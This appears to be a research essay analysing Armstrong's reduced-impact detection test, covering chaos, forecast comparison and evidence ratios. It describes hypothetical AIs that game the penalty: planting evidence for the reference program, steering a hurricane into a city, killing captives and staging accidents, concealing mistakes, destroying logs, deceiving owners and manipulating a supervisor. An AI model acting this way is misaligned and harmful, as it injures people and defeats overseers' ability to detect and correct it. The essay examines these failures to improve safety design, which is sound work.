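### An AI that advertises the reference program

The AI can still affect what the samples contain, which leads to what Armstrong calls an "obvious failure mode". Clippy expands, finds out whether run-e ran, and spreads the answer, along with its paperclips, throughout the region it can reach. Suppose it stamps the answer on every factory, so that each piece of data gives 10^-3 nats of evidence about run-e as well. The superintelligence now needs about 4,500 pieces of data for either program. Clippy passes the test because the two programs have the same impact, even though that impact is enormous.

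The flaw is that the AI can change both quantities the test compares. It can make itself as hard to detect as run-e, or make run-e as easy to detect as itself.

As a remedy, Armstrong suggested counting only independent evidence, meaning evidence for run-e that is not also evidence for Clippy. If Clippy writes "run-e lived!" all over the universe, the writing is strong evidence that Clippy exists, so it wouldn't count. He added that the point deserved more thought.

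One gap is that Clippy might create evidence for run-e without revealing itself. It could arrange for a newspaper to report that a laboratory had once spent an hour listing the digits of e. An ordinary journalist might have written the same article, so it is good evidence for run-e and almost none for Clippy. Armstrong's rule would count the article, so Clippy would have raised its own allowance. An article or two wouldn't hide a planet full of factories but might hide something smaller.

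The baseline suggests a stricter rule, in which the designers could define run-e's detectability as the evidence it would leave in the off-world, where Clippy's signal failed. The superintelligence would then compare futures where run-e started and futures where it didn't, all without Clippy. Nobody would stamp the factories or brief the journalist in any of them, so only the faint radiation would remain. The allowance would stay at about 4.5 × 10^20 samples whatever Clippy did, provided that the AI estimated the off-world honestly.

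## Chaos: diverging histories and unchanged forecasts

Even run-e, which only lists the digits of e in a shielded room, changes the weather. The little radiation that escapes warms the air outside, and some molecules that would have collided miss each other. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences grow exponentially. Within weeks, storms are in different places than they would have been. People then miss different trains and meet different strangers, and long before year 50 the world where the program ran and the world where the gas blocked its signal differ almost everywhere on Earth.

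Better shielding would not prevent this. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. The only outside influence on them is the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe. By the atoms' 56th collision, the electron has noticeably changed where they collide. A molecule in ordinary air collides 56 times in about a hundred-millionth of a second, and no shield can reduce a computer's influence to that of one distant electron.

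If impact meant the difference between the two histories, every AI would have an enormous impact, including one that did nothing. The test avoids this only if it compares what an observer could have predicted in each case.

### Estimating first and subtracting second

A reader of *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested comparing the histories directly. The example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. An AI can alter a five-by-five patch, and the comparison involves running the game with and without the AI and counting the squares that end up different. Armstrong replied that this might work in theory but could be too chaotic to be much use. Flipping one square at random can change a large part of a busy board, so a meaningless flip and a deliberate plan could get similar counts.

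His own penalty compares forecasts. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI estimates how probable an outcome is if its program runs, then how probable it is if the program never runs, and only then subtracts. Chaos would be a problem for an AI that estimated the difference directly. If it suspected that running the program would move a hurricane from one part of the world to another, it would know that the difference was large, even with no idea where the hurricane would be.

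Suppose that one hurricane will hit a coast made up of 100 equal stretches, and that the warm air from the AI's computer can change which stretch it hits. Nobody can predict the stretch, so each has a 1 per cent chance whether or not the AI is running, and the total variation distance between the two forecasts is 0. But the hurricane would hit the same stretch in both histories only one time in a hundred, so an AI that estimated the difference between the histories would put it at 0.99.

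Now suppose the AI aims the hurricane at one particular town. The forecast with the AI gives that town's stretch a 100 per cent chance of being hit, the forecast without it still gives each stretch 1 per cent, and the total variation distance between the forecasts is 0.99. The expected difference between the histories is 0.99, the same as for the AI that only warmed the air, so only the comparison of forecasts distinguishes the two AIs.

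### The doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a rule for changing a number between 0 and 1. Double the number, drop any whole-number part, and repeat:

x → 2x mod 1

Repeatedly doubling a number and dropping the whole-number part takes 0.3 to 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), then 0.4, then 0.8. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that has crossed the binary point. It helps to think of the numbers as points on a circle, with 0 and 1 as the same point.

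Let x stand for the state of the weather, and let the AI's heat nudge the starting value by (1/3) × 2^-50, or about 3 × 10^-16. The gap between the nudged and the original history doubles at every step. After 50 steps it is a third of the circle, and it stays that size, because doubling a third gives two thirds, which is a third measured the other way round. (A nudge of exactly 2^-50 would grow to one full circle at step 50 and vanish.)

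If an observer knows only the first 30 binary digits of the starting value, the possible values form a range 2^-30 wide. The nudge moves this range by (1/3) × 2^-20 of its width, and that fraction, about 3 × 10^-7, is the total variation distance. Each step doubles both the range and the shift, so the distance stays the same until step 30, when the range covers the whole circle evenly. Rotating an even spread around a circle doesn't change it, so from then on the distance is exactly 0. The observer would learn nothing about the nudge even from seeing the exact value at step 30.

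A second observer knows the starting value to within 2^-70. This range is about 350,000 times narrower than the nudge, so the nudged and original ranges don't overlap, and the observer can tell the two cases apart with certainty. At step 68 each range covers a quarter of the circle, and they still don't overlap because their centers are a third of the circle apart. At step 69 each covers half the circle and they partly overlap, so the distance falls to 2/3 and the observer would guess right five times in six. At step 70 both ranges cover the whole circle, so the distance drops to 0.

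| Step | Gap between the histories (share of the circle) | Distance for the observer with 30 digits | Distance for the observer with 70 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^-16 | 3 × 10^-7 | 1 |
| 29 | 2 × 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 × 10^-7 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 68 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 69 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 70 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The histories diverge, but the forecasts become more alike. More computing power wouldn't help either observer, since the arithmetic is trivial. Only knowing the starting state more precisely would help, and each extra binary digit would extend the forecast by one step.

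The doubling map favours the AI in one respect, because it destroys the digits it drops, while classical physics is reversible and destroys nothing. A reversible version, the baker's map, puts each dropped digit at the front of a second number, y. An observer who could read y exactly would recover every dropped digit, and the distances would stay at 3 × 10^-7 and 1 forever. If noise hides everything after the first 20 digits of y, the distances still fall to 0, but 20 steps later, at steps 50 and 90. Chaos moves the evidence into ever finer detail, so the test also needs the noise in the slice to hide it.

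Armstrong's warning about the order of the steps also applies when the formula includes the observer P, because the AI's module P′ directly estimates the gap or ratio between P's two forecasts. Suppose P has 70 digits and P′ has 30. At step 60, P′ can't predict where the number is in either history, but it can calculate that P's two ranges are each about a thousandth of the circle wide and a third of the circle apart, so P would be certain to detect the nudge. The AI would then assign the maximum penalty to a puff of warm air. The formula works only if P's own knowledge runs out before the date of the slice.

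### The sneeze and the hurricane

Yudkowsky raised the butterfly effect in the comments under the 2012 post, while arguing that an AI might use nanotechnology to cancel its own side effects. He wrote that physics "is just not that stable". If the transistors in a computer fire in a different pattern, even inside a sterilised box, the effects spread outwards and grow.

Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the AI's current beliefs. Moving electrons one way or another in the AI's circuits may decide whether a claim about the future comes true, such as that a hurricane will hit Florida in October, but the AI would give the claim much the same probability either way. Christiano didn't think this was only because of the AI's ignorance. He argued that if a chaotic system has a lot of randomness going into it, its outcomes settle into the same overall distribution even after quite large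 changes to some of the inputs. He said that what he did today would not significantly affect the odds of a coin flip tomorrow, "even if I'm omniscient".

Yudkowsky gives an example in which someone asks an AI that only answers questions whether a certain computer program ever halts. The AI says yes, and seeing the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

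Christiano replied that the AI could hardly know what the sneeze would do. He compared the hurricane to an XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. The XOR of a set of yes-or-no events is "yes" if an odd number of them happen, so changing any one event always changes the result. A commenter on the forum post *Does butterfly affect?* similarly compares chaos to whether the total of a long list of numbers is odd or even. Changing any single number can flip the answer, but knowing one number doesn't help you guess it unless you also know about the others.

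Suppose the hurricane depends on the sneeze and 1,000 other events in this way, and the AI can predict each of the 1,000 correctly 99 per cent of the time. For two of these events, it gets the XOR right if both predictions are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The correlation between a prediction and the truth is twice the chance of being right, minus one. It is 0.98 for one event and 0.9604 for two, which is 0.98². Correlations multiply in this way as long as the errors are independent, so for 1,000 events the correlation is

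0.98^1000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^-9

The AI would predict the hurricane correctly about 50.00000008 per cent of the time. Adding the sneeze changes its forecast by less than two parts in a billion, which is far too little to affect any sensible penalty.

A reader called wedrifid answered, "This just isn't true." Wedrifid argued that, by the laws of physics, the world with the sneeze has no hurricane and the world without it has one, and that the "background probability" Christiano mentioned only reflects somebody's ignorance of what will happen. Wedrifid also corrected Christiano's claim that one event is informative only to somebody with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Any information at all about every one of the others is enough. Christiano replied that the information shrinks exponentially with the number of events that are not almost perfectly known, and that telling 2^(-billion)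 apart from 0 "seems pedantic".

Wedrifid was right that the histories diverge, and Christiano was right that the forecasts barely change. The penalty uses the forecasts, but Wedrifid's objection would apply if the AI predicted much more accurately. If its predictions were wrong only one time in a million instead of one in a hundred, the correlation over 1,000 events would be 0.998. The AI could then predict that the sneeze would change the chance of the hurricane from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

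Christiano added that the argument also holds in a deterministic universe because of Yao's XOR lemma, a result in the theory of computation. Roughly, if each of many bits is somewhat hard to compute, their XOR is almost impossible to predict with limited computing power. The lemma applies to P′, the AI's own module, but not to P, which has unlimited computing power and can fail to predict only when it lacks information. P lacks information about quantum events after the switch, and Christiano noted that a realistic chaotic system contains astronomical numbers of them. Another reader gave the clearest example: if a random bit is XORed with the AI's output, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the AI chose.

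Wedrifid then replaced the sneeze with a better example. The program in the question is built so that proving it halts also proves a theorem, which leads to a new understanding of some applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. The early steps aren't chaotic, and a capable AI could foresee them. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable effect would be enough to restore his objection. In his own version, the answer makes a researcher break off a relationship, and the AI then goes to great lengths to reunite the couple. The XOR argument doesn't cover cases like these, and Christiano didn't claim that it did. He relied instead on his scheme in which the penalty covers only the next hour and people read the answer afterwards.

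### Changing the outcome without changing the odds

Armstrong and Levinstein use a voter to make the same distinction. On the morning of a very close election, an AI serves a capricious man apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Partly for that reason, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and his vote decides the election for her. Although the breakfast had a large effect, they don't think it should count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. They propose counting only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand.

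Suppose there are a million other voters, each as likely to choose Alice as Bob, and that apricots make this man 10 percentage points more likely to vote for Alice. His vote matters only if the others tie, which has a probability of about 0.0008, so the breakfast raises Alice's chance of winning by about 0.00008. If the AI knew that the others would tie, the same breakfast would raise her chance by 10 points. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein count this dependence on the AI's knowledge as an advantage, because the less precisely an AI can predict something, the closer its two probabilities will usually be, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones.

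Park asks why philosophical theories of causation disagree about the butterfly effect. He doesn't discuss the 2012 exchange, but his distinctions can be applied to it. His example is the traditional one, a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil before a tornado in Texas. He distinguishes the precise way in which an event happens, down to the last molecule, from the event under a rough description such as "the butterfly flaps". A rough description covers a whole region of possible exact states. In a chaotic system this region stretches into thin filaments that spread through all the states the system can reach, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. After long enough, the chance of a later event B no longer depends on whether the earlier event A happened:

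P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows

The probabilities with and without the flap are exactly equal only in the limit of infinite time, but Park notes that they become indistinguishable in finite time. So if a tornado has a one-in-a-million chance of striking a given place at a given hour, it has that chance whether or not the butterfly flaps.

Yet suppose the butterfly did flap and the tornado did happen. Without the flap, the tornado would again have had a one-in-a-million chance, so it almost certainly wouldn't have happened. The tornado therefore depends on the flap, even though the flap didn't make it more probable. Park describes a change in the distant past as re-rolling the dice. He thinks the ordinary word "cause" has no settled meaning here, because people usually expect an effect both to depend on its cause and to be made more probable by it, and here only the first is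 true.

An observer can therefore fail to find evidence for two different reasons. If a man sneezes in London one moment before the tornado touches down in Texas, the tornado is just as probable with the sneeze as without it, because no change to the sneeze could affect it. The tornado is also equally probable with or without the butterfly's flap, but here the reason is that the many changes to the flap that would have prevented the tornado are too finely mixed with those that wouldn't. The detection test gives both the same score. An AI that the test rates as low-impact may therefore have run 50 years ago, and without it none of the storms since, including the ones that killed people, would have happened. Other people are alive because other storms didn't form. Nobody could have predicted who would die and who would be saved, and the expected number of deaths is the same with or without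 the AI.

Park's result applies to anything that can control only rough events. He adds that the odds stay equal unless the starting states are "pathologically tailored" towards an outcome, which would take god-like control and prediction. An AI with a little of this ability could deliberately use chaos to favour an outcome, not just disturb the system.

One commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* objected to the idea that background noise drowns out the butterfly. The commenter wrote that the weather follows its own rules perfectly and that "noise" is the name for small effects we haven't calculated. A sufficiently advanced forecaster that tracked every other wingbeat on Earth could find that one more made a real difference to the chance of a tornado. The test's designers therefore settle how much of the AI's effect chaos can conceal when they choose the background information b.

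### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Park puts the timescale on which the weather becomes chaotic at about 14 days. For a double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod, it is about five seconds. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), nobody can predict the weather more than 10 days ahead, however intelligent they are. Beyond that limit, averages of past weather forecast better than a more detailed model of the atmosphere.

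These figures are rough, and a small disturbance doesn't always grow at the same speed. Park mentions that errors a few kilometres across grow quickly, but that how much they spread to larger scales varies a great deal. In some weeks, the warm air from an AI may change the weather very little.

Such details would matter if P examined the world after two weeks, but not after 50 years. If forecast errors double every two days, they double about 9,100 times in 50 years, so b would have to describe the atmosphere about 10^2,700 times as precisely as a description good enough for a two-week forecast. Nothing physical can be known that precisely. The full equations for a fluid may limit forecasting even more, since according to Park they have a horizon beyond which no forecast can reach, however exact the starting data.

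Weather services have begun to run machine-learning models alongside their physical ones, and the new models may well extend useful forecasts. But even an extra few months would leave forecasts decades short of the slice. Such an improvement would matter far more to a version of the test with an early slice, such as one that begins two hours after the experiment.

Other systems on Earth diverge faster or slower than the weather. AI Impacts estimates that chaotic networks of neurons become unpredictable in less than a second, so people's choices may differ between the two worlds soon after the first difference reaches them. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle might also be chaotic, but probably on a timescale of at least 100,000 years. At year 50, the mantle's currents will be practically the same in both worlds, and chaos would not yet have scrambled a disturbance to them.

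### An AI that cannot unravel chaos

Armstrong's early versions, in which the AI compares its own forecasts, rely on the AI being unable to "unravel chaos and entropy" and keep track of every piece of information. His example in the 2012 post is a box with a partition and a different gas on each side. If somebody is about to remove the partition, the average pressure is worth remembering, but the separate pressures don't help predict the gases' final state. An AI that stores only averages will forecast the same future for many different starting states.

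In Armstrong's paperclip experiment of February 2013, the antimatter bomb and the chaotic cloud of gas around the box deal with different kinds of trace. The bomb is needed to destroy the paperclip, a stable object that would last for decades in turbulent air. Warm air and stray radiation can leak out before the bomb goes off, but they have to cross the cloud, where each collision amplifies any difference they carry. Armstrong later moved the examination to year 50, which gave the Earth's own atmosphere time to amplify such differences in place of the cloud.

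Armstrong thought an AI cleverer than its designers expected "will simply do nothing", because its penalty rises. In terms of the doubling map, such an AI knows 70 digits when its designers thought it knew 30.

Armstrong gave an example in the 2012 comments, where his penalty used a large set of measurements of the world, including the Dow Jones average. Suppose a company working on safe AI will float on the stock market tomorrow and will publish the results of its first test just before. The AI could then predict that the Dow would close higher if its program worked than if the random event erased it. Every working program would incur a large penalty, so the AI would produce a blank one. For the AI to be useful, the designers would want measurements that small causes affect only unpredictably, and he suggested using the market's volatility instead of its level. But large causes still have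 to affect those measurements fairly predictably, or the penalty won't detect a takeover. He called this "a tall order".

A reader objected that doing nothing isn't neutral either. If an AI refuses to answer, its creator will probably go on to build a different one, which may change the future more than any answer would. Another commenter replied that the random event also produces a blank output when it erases the AI's work. People respond the same way whether the AI or the event left the output blank, so there is nothing to penalise.

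That reply works for an AI somewhat better at forecasting than the designers expected, but not for one that could predict chaotic systems perfectly. The random event is physical, so the path a particle takes changes how the air around it moves, and a perfect forecaster would foresee different storms whatever the program contained. A blank output, the paperclip and the takeover would then all get the maximum distance of 1, so the penalty would no longer restrain the AI from pursuing u. The same happens sooner in the version with the on switch, because the processor of an AI that does nothing still gives off heat. As its foresight increases, the AI is useful at first, then does nothing, and finally acts without restraint. This last stage is out of reach if forecasting 50 years of weather is impossible, but an AI forecasting only two hours ahead, as in the experiment with the bomb, has far less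 chaos to overcome.

### Traces that chaos does not erase

A commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* pointed out that a stable state is the opposite of chaos. Written records are designed to be stable. A draught that moves a notebook doesn't change the entry in it, and a clerk who copies the entry will usually correct a smudged letter. A dated entry describing the AI's paperclip will therefore still be legible in year 50, however much the weather has changed, and will identify the AI as well as it did the day it was written.

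News is harder to remove because people copy it. Suppose a newspaper reports the experiment in 100,000 copies, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of surviving for 50 years. The chance that at least one survives is 99.995 per cent. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done anything, which could influence the development of AI, economic policy and philosophy. Some of those influences would be as unpredictable as the weather, but an AI could foresee a public debate about whether to build more such machines.

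Light that escapes into space also avoids chaos, because it meets almost nothing. If a 100-watt computer runs for an hour and all its heat eventually leaves as infrared light, it sends out about 2 × 10^25 photons. At 50 light-years, about one passes through every 150,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Nepal. The photons are hard to find because they are so few and the Earth and the Sun send out so many more, but an observer with exact data could trace them back, because nothing has scrambled their directions. The designers therefore have to rely on noise alone to conceal this light, without the chaos that helps in the atmosphere.

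An expanding AI leaves traces of a different kind, because it replaces those that are lost. Armstrong begins his 2012 post with a game against the chess computer Deep Blue, in which he would know very little about the moves in advance but would know that he was going to lose. Tiny things can change the course of the game, but the result is predictable because the machine responds to every change with a move that still leads to a win. A powerful AI whose goal is to build factories responds to the weather in the same way. If a storm sinks one shipment of steel, the AI sends another. The factories may stand in different places in different possible histories, but nearly all the histories contain factories.

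In the earlier coast example, the AI that warmed the air only changed which stretch the hurricane hit. If an AI instead built factories on every stretch, they would appear in the forecast with the AI but not in the forecast without it, and the total variation distance between the two forecasts would stay close to 1 however long P waited.

### When the test survives

So the butterfly effect doesn't defeat the test if the designers compare forecasts and if P's forecasts for year 50 are no better than the averages. For the weather, the second condition holds for any description of the world that people could actually write down. The designers would have to define b as the exact state of every particle to break it.

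The rest depends on the route each trace takes. Heat from the processor passes through the air into the weather, where noise and chaos together make it undetectable. The paperclip, the notebook, the electricity bill and the memories of the staff don't pass through anything chaotic, so the designers have to deal with them one at a time. That is why Armstrong needed the bomb, and later the private room and somebody to shake it. If two AIs made identical paperclips in identical rooms and a visitor photographed only one of the clips, the AI that made that clip would fail the test.

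## Effects that matter but leave little evidence

Chaos hides an AI's accidental effects because they barely change the forecasts. But an AI that aims for an outcome makes it more likely, so the outcome is evidence that the AI ran. The less likely the outcome would have been without the AI, the stronger the evidence, regardless of how many people the outcome affects.

### The price of choosing an outcome

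Suppose that Alice and Bob are exactly level before an election, and the AI makes sure Alice wins. It might do this through the breakfast it serves to one wavering voter, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's example, except that this AI knows what the breakfast will do. By year 50, P has plenty of data about Alice's government, such as the laws it passed and the roads it built. But these would look the same if she had won without help, as she does in half of the futures in the off-world. The data are therefore twice as probable with the AI as without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

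More generally, let E be an event that had probability p anyway, and suppose that P expects the AI to make E certain. If the consequences of E look the same whoever caused it, then for any data g:

P(g | X) = P(g | E)

P(g | ¬X) = p × P(g | E) + (1 − p) × P(g | not E)

The second quantity is at least p × P(g | E), so the first divided by the second is at most 1/p. Even if P reads the entire slice, the ratio can't exceed 1/p unless the AI's methods leave traces of their own, such as a log on a hacked voting machine. The ratio can also be lower. If P couldn't tell from the AI's design which candidate it would favour, Alice's victory would be no evidence that the AI had been switched on.

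| Chance of the event without the AI | Highest likelihood ratio | Bits of evidence | Highest total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 90 | 90 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.999 |

A bit is the evidence from one choice between two equally likely outcomes, and each bit doubles the ratio. The paper's threshold of 10 to 1 therefore allows about 3.3 bits, and the 90 to 1 of the digits-of-e test allows about 6.5. The AI could settle three independent, evenly balanced events under the first threshold and six under the second. Settling ten would give a ratio of 1,024 to 1, which exceeds both.

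In the digits-of-e test, even one election supplies 0.7 of the 4.5 nats of evidence that the superintelligence needs. If Clippy is otherwise as hard to detect as run-e, the superintelligence needs about 15 per cent fewer samples to detect it, and the penalty (run-e's sample count divided by Clippy's) rises from 1 to about 1.18. With μ at 0.01, this lowers Clippy's score by 0.0018. If Alice's victory would raise u by 0.005, Clippy still has a reason to arrange it.

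The ratio doesn't depend on the stakes. An AI that decides a coin toss produces a ratio of 2, and so does one that tips an international crisis into nuclear war, if the crisis was as likely as not to end that way. A catastrophe also produces a lower ratio in a world where it was already likely. Suppose that in half of the off-world's futures, some other developer's AI seizes the planet. An AI that seized it first, and made the result look like the other takeover, would produce a ratio of only 2. If the chance of a takeover in the off-world were one in a billion, the ratio would be a billion.

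Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* collects situations for checking impact measures. Filan is less sure than Armstrong and Levinstein that the breakfast that decides the election should count as low impact. He worries that an AI allowed to affect many "close calls" could put a lot of selection pressure on important features of the world. The evidence allowance limits how many close calls the AI can affect, because the seventh or eighth independent one takes it over either threshold, but the AI can still pick the few that matter most.

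He also describes a variation, suggested by Armstrong, in which the voter's choice depends on whether the AI cooks a normal breakfast or a "mega-breakfast" that no one else could make. His instinct is that the AI should cook the normal one. The test might also favor the normal breakfast, but only because of the cooking. A written description of the mega-breakfast would be overwhelming evidence that the AI had been switched on, whereas the election would still add only a factor of 2.

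The allowance also applies to each AI separately. If a hundred AIs each decide one balanced election, each produces a ratio of 2, although the combined result would happen by chance only about once in 10^30 times. Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known issue that a series of low-impact AIs may together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch, and it isn't obvious that it would stop a hundred copies with the same goal from tilting a hundred elections the same way. Designers could instead start all the copies through a single noisy wire, so that the off-world contains none of them and they share one allowance, but separate companies are unlikely to share a wire.

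In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky describes an extreme case that he credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if either does nothing, the other does all of it. Each can reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so neither registers an impact, however large the task. An AI might even build its own backup to get this effect. Comparing the outcome with a world where the AI was never switched on would catch that, because the backup wouldn't exist in that world, but it wouldn't help if the designers had supplied both AIs.

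### Hurricanes on purpose

If an AI can't avoid rearranging the atmosphere, an impact measure may give it no reason not to rearrange it to suit its own goals. Yudkowsky calls this problem chaotic permissiveness, and Filan made a test case of it called Chaotic Hurricanes. An AI has to cool a data centre, and whatever it does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, with the total staying about the same. It can do nothing, or it can cool the centre in the ordinary way, which sends some hurricanes to uninhabited land. It can also engulf the industrial nations in hurricanes, so that they stop emitting the greenhouse gases that make the centre harder to cool. Filan wants an impact measure that leads the AI to cool the centre in the ordinary way. A measure that counts hurricanes or displaced air molecules can't do this, because it gives ordinary cooling the same score as engulfing the industrial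 nations.

The detection test can usually tell them apart. Suppose there are 30 hurricanes, each with a one in five chance of striking an industrial country, and the AI makes all of them do so. That outcome is 5^30, or about 10^21, times as likely with the AI on as with it off. P can detect this from where the storms landed, without noticing any change in their number. In a companion case, Chaotic Weather, the AI can cool the centre by bringing on an ice age. This is just as easy to detect, because there is almost no chance of an ice age within 50 years with the AI off.

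A single storm is harder to detect. In the earlier example of a coast with 100 equal stretches, aiming one hurricane at a chosen town gives a ratio of 100, just over the higher threshold. But the AI could wait until a hurricane is already approaching a city and has an even chance of hitting it. The hurricane would approach whether or not the AI was on, so its approach is not evidence of the AI. The AI could then destroy the city by turning the even chance into a certainty, which gives a ratio of 2, the same as for swinging an evenly split election.

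Steering a chaotic system would take some skill. In the doubling map, an AI that knows the first 30 binary digits of the starting number can shift the number by up to a millionth and so choose, to within about one part in a thousand, where it will be after 20 steps. Chaos amplifies the planned nudge just as it amplifies an accidental one. But the AI's knowledge runs out at step 30, so it can't usefully plan a nudge for step 40 and has to keep measuring and nudging. Since weather forecasts fail after about 10 days, it would have to steer a hurricane in the last week or so before landfall, using instruments and machines outside its room that could leave evidence of their own.

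Suppose an AI steers a hurricane into a city. By year 50, the weather carries no trace of the steering. Rebuilt streets, insurance claims and graves show that the hurricane hit the city, but not that anybody aimed it. To tell whether the storm was aimed, designers would have to inspect the AI's reasoning for signs that it was choosing where the storm went. That requires an account of what it means for a machine to aim at something, which the detection test was meant to do without.

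### Harm that fades, and harm that hides in a total

Unlike the ruin of a city, one person's suffering may leave no record that lasts for decades. Suppose that somebody murdered Armstrong and Levinstein's forgotten Londoner in 1850 and that the police never found the body. The murder has left no more trace than he has, so the test would count it as low impact. That may be accurate for present-day London, but it leaves out the very large impact on the man himself.

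His death also changed who is alive now. Had he lived, he might have had children and by now hundreds of descendants, who would have married people who in fact married others. P can't detect this because the off-world forecast specifies only roughly how many people there will be and what they will be like, not which people will exist.

An AI could take advantage of this. If it needed a password, it could hold a man captive for a week, kill him and arrange for his boat to be found empty. Suppose each such killing has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving something that would still identify the AI in year 50. The test then protects large groups much better than individuals, because the chance that P finds something is about 1 per cent with ten victims and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

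Harm can also be too thinly spread to see. Counting only foreseeable effects makes Yudkowsky uneasy, and he asks in *Low impact* whether an AI could then release poisons into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. The detection test doesn't need names, since P can look at the number of deaths. But a number hides a good deal. Suppose that a disease kills about 100,000 people in a year, and that a poison which soon breaks down adds m more deaths of the same kind. If the deaths are independent, the yearly total varies by about 316 through chance alone, and the average likelihood ratio is

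e^(m² / 100,000)

A hundred extra deaths give a ratio of 1.1. The ratio reaches 10 at about 480 deaths and 90 at about 670.

Those figures assume that P gives the exact number of people the disease would have killed, but P can only forecast that number from what was known before the switch event. If the forecast could easily be wrong by 10,000, then during the year the AI could kill about 15,000 people before the ratio reached 10, and about 21,000 before it reached 90.

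Checking earlier, or continuously, would catch more of these effects. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong proposed penalising the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI couldn't take over the world and clean up afterwards. Under that rule the captive and his empty boat would count at the time, but the harmless traces that the 50-year wait is meant to erase would count too. One reader objected that in a hundred million years the world will look very different simply because people once used the AI for something, so the largest deviation will be enormous whatever the AI does. He suggested giving later moments exponentially less weight.

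### Harmless acts that anyone could detect

The test is just as unreliable for trivial effects that leave clear evidence. If the AI carves its name and the date into a park bench that is still there in year 50, the ratio may be a billion, whereas tipping the crisis into nuclear war gave a ratio of 2.

Yudkowsky wants an impact measure to rate an AI's cure for cancer as low impact, along with its consequences, such as people noticing that they are well, hospitals losing income and the population rising. He wants it to rate an AI shutting down a nuclear power plant and releasing radioactivity as high impact. He doubts that a general measure can separate the two without some judgement about which changes are good. Measuring impact by what a future observer could detect tends to rank them the wrong way round. A cure for cancer would be plain to anyone for decades. A release of iodine-131, which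 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, would have vanished long before year 50, and the thyroid cancers it caused might be hard to distinguish from the usual number.

He also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, sorting a plan's effects by size so that the AI's operators can check the largest ones. For this to work, every effect that is large in the ordinary sense must be at the top of the list. Sorting by detectability would put the bench first and the war near the bottom.

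### A reason to keep people ignorant

An AI can lower its penalty by having fewer effects or by hiding them. In Filan's Pink Car case, adapted from Yudkowsky, an AI has to paint a car pink. The owner will then notice and post about it online, which changes a large number of computers and minds in ways that are hard to reverse. The AI could prevent this by tricking the owner into not noticing the new colour. Under the detection test, an AI should finish its task and otherwise keep the world as close as possible to one in which it was never active, and Filan says that any measure of this kind has this problem.

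*Low impact* also considers a more capable AI, which might edit people's brains so that they don't notice what it has changed, or edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. These edits might themselves leave evidence, in which case the AI would avoid them. Small, plausible lies are less likely to leave evidence. Misleading one person about a car adds nothing to the penalty by itself, because the formula counts what people know only as evidence that the AI was switched on.

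Penalizing an AI for leaving evidence that it ran conflicts with oversight. People who supervise an AI want logs, audits and witnesses that last. If the designers keep a complete log for 50 years, a future observer can tell that the AI ran, whatever else it did. The penalty then either reaches its maximum for every plan or gives the AI a reason to destroy the log. If the designers overwrite the AI's mind after an hour, as Armstrong's design requires, they destroy what an investigator would need after an accident. The penalty also hinders experiments. Researchers who learn something from running the AI will act differently afterwards, which is evidence that it ran, so the AI has a reason to teach them as little as possible.

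Penalising an AI for detectable effects can discourage it from admitting mistakes. Suppose that an AI accidentally wipes a clinic's appointment book. If it confesses, there is a 90 per cent chance that the confession will still be on file in year 50. If it keeps quiet, people will blame an ordinary computer fault and forget about it. Confessing raises the total variation distance to at least 0.9, while silence leaves it near 0. With μ at 1, the penalty for confessing would cancel nearly all the reward the AI could get from its task. Designers could exempt confessions from the penalty, but the AI would still have a reason to prevent people from discovering its mistakes themselves.

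An AI that receives a new task every day can also have an incentive to manipulate its supervisor. In the case that Filan calls Supervisor Manipulation, the AI works out one evening that its supervisor will probably ask for something drastic the next day, such as a new ice age. It could manipulate him into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. If u rewards completed tasks, the AI would do better this way, since it would get no reward for refusing the ice age and a huge penalty for bringing it about. As far as Filan knew, every published impact measure failed this case in its default form. He allows that manipulation might be defensible if the AI served many users whom nobody could trust with large changes, but not if it had a trustworthy operator. Preventing it would require something besides an impact penalty, such as limiting what the AI can predict about its supervisor or do to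 him, or building the AI to accept correction for its own sake.

### When doing nothing is the better choice

In his first objection to Armstrong, in 2012, Yudkowsky expected the AI to conceal its impact by deploying nanotechnology everywhere to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back towards the path it would have followed if the AI had stayed off. *Low impact* also describes an AI that spreads across galaxies to hold everything in its expected state, and one that sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

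These plans make sense only for an AI that compares histories. An AI that compares forecasts has no single path to return to and no butterfly effects to cancel. Forcing the world onto one path would mean steering it on an enormous scale. Even making a single hurricane hit its most likely stretch of coast would give a ratio of 100.

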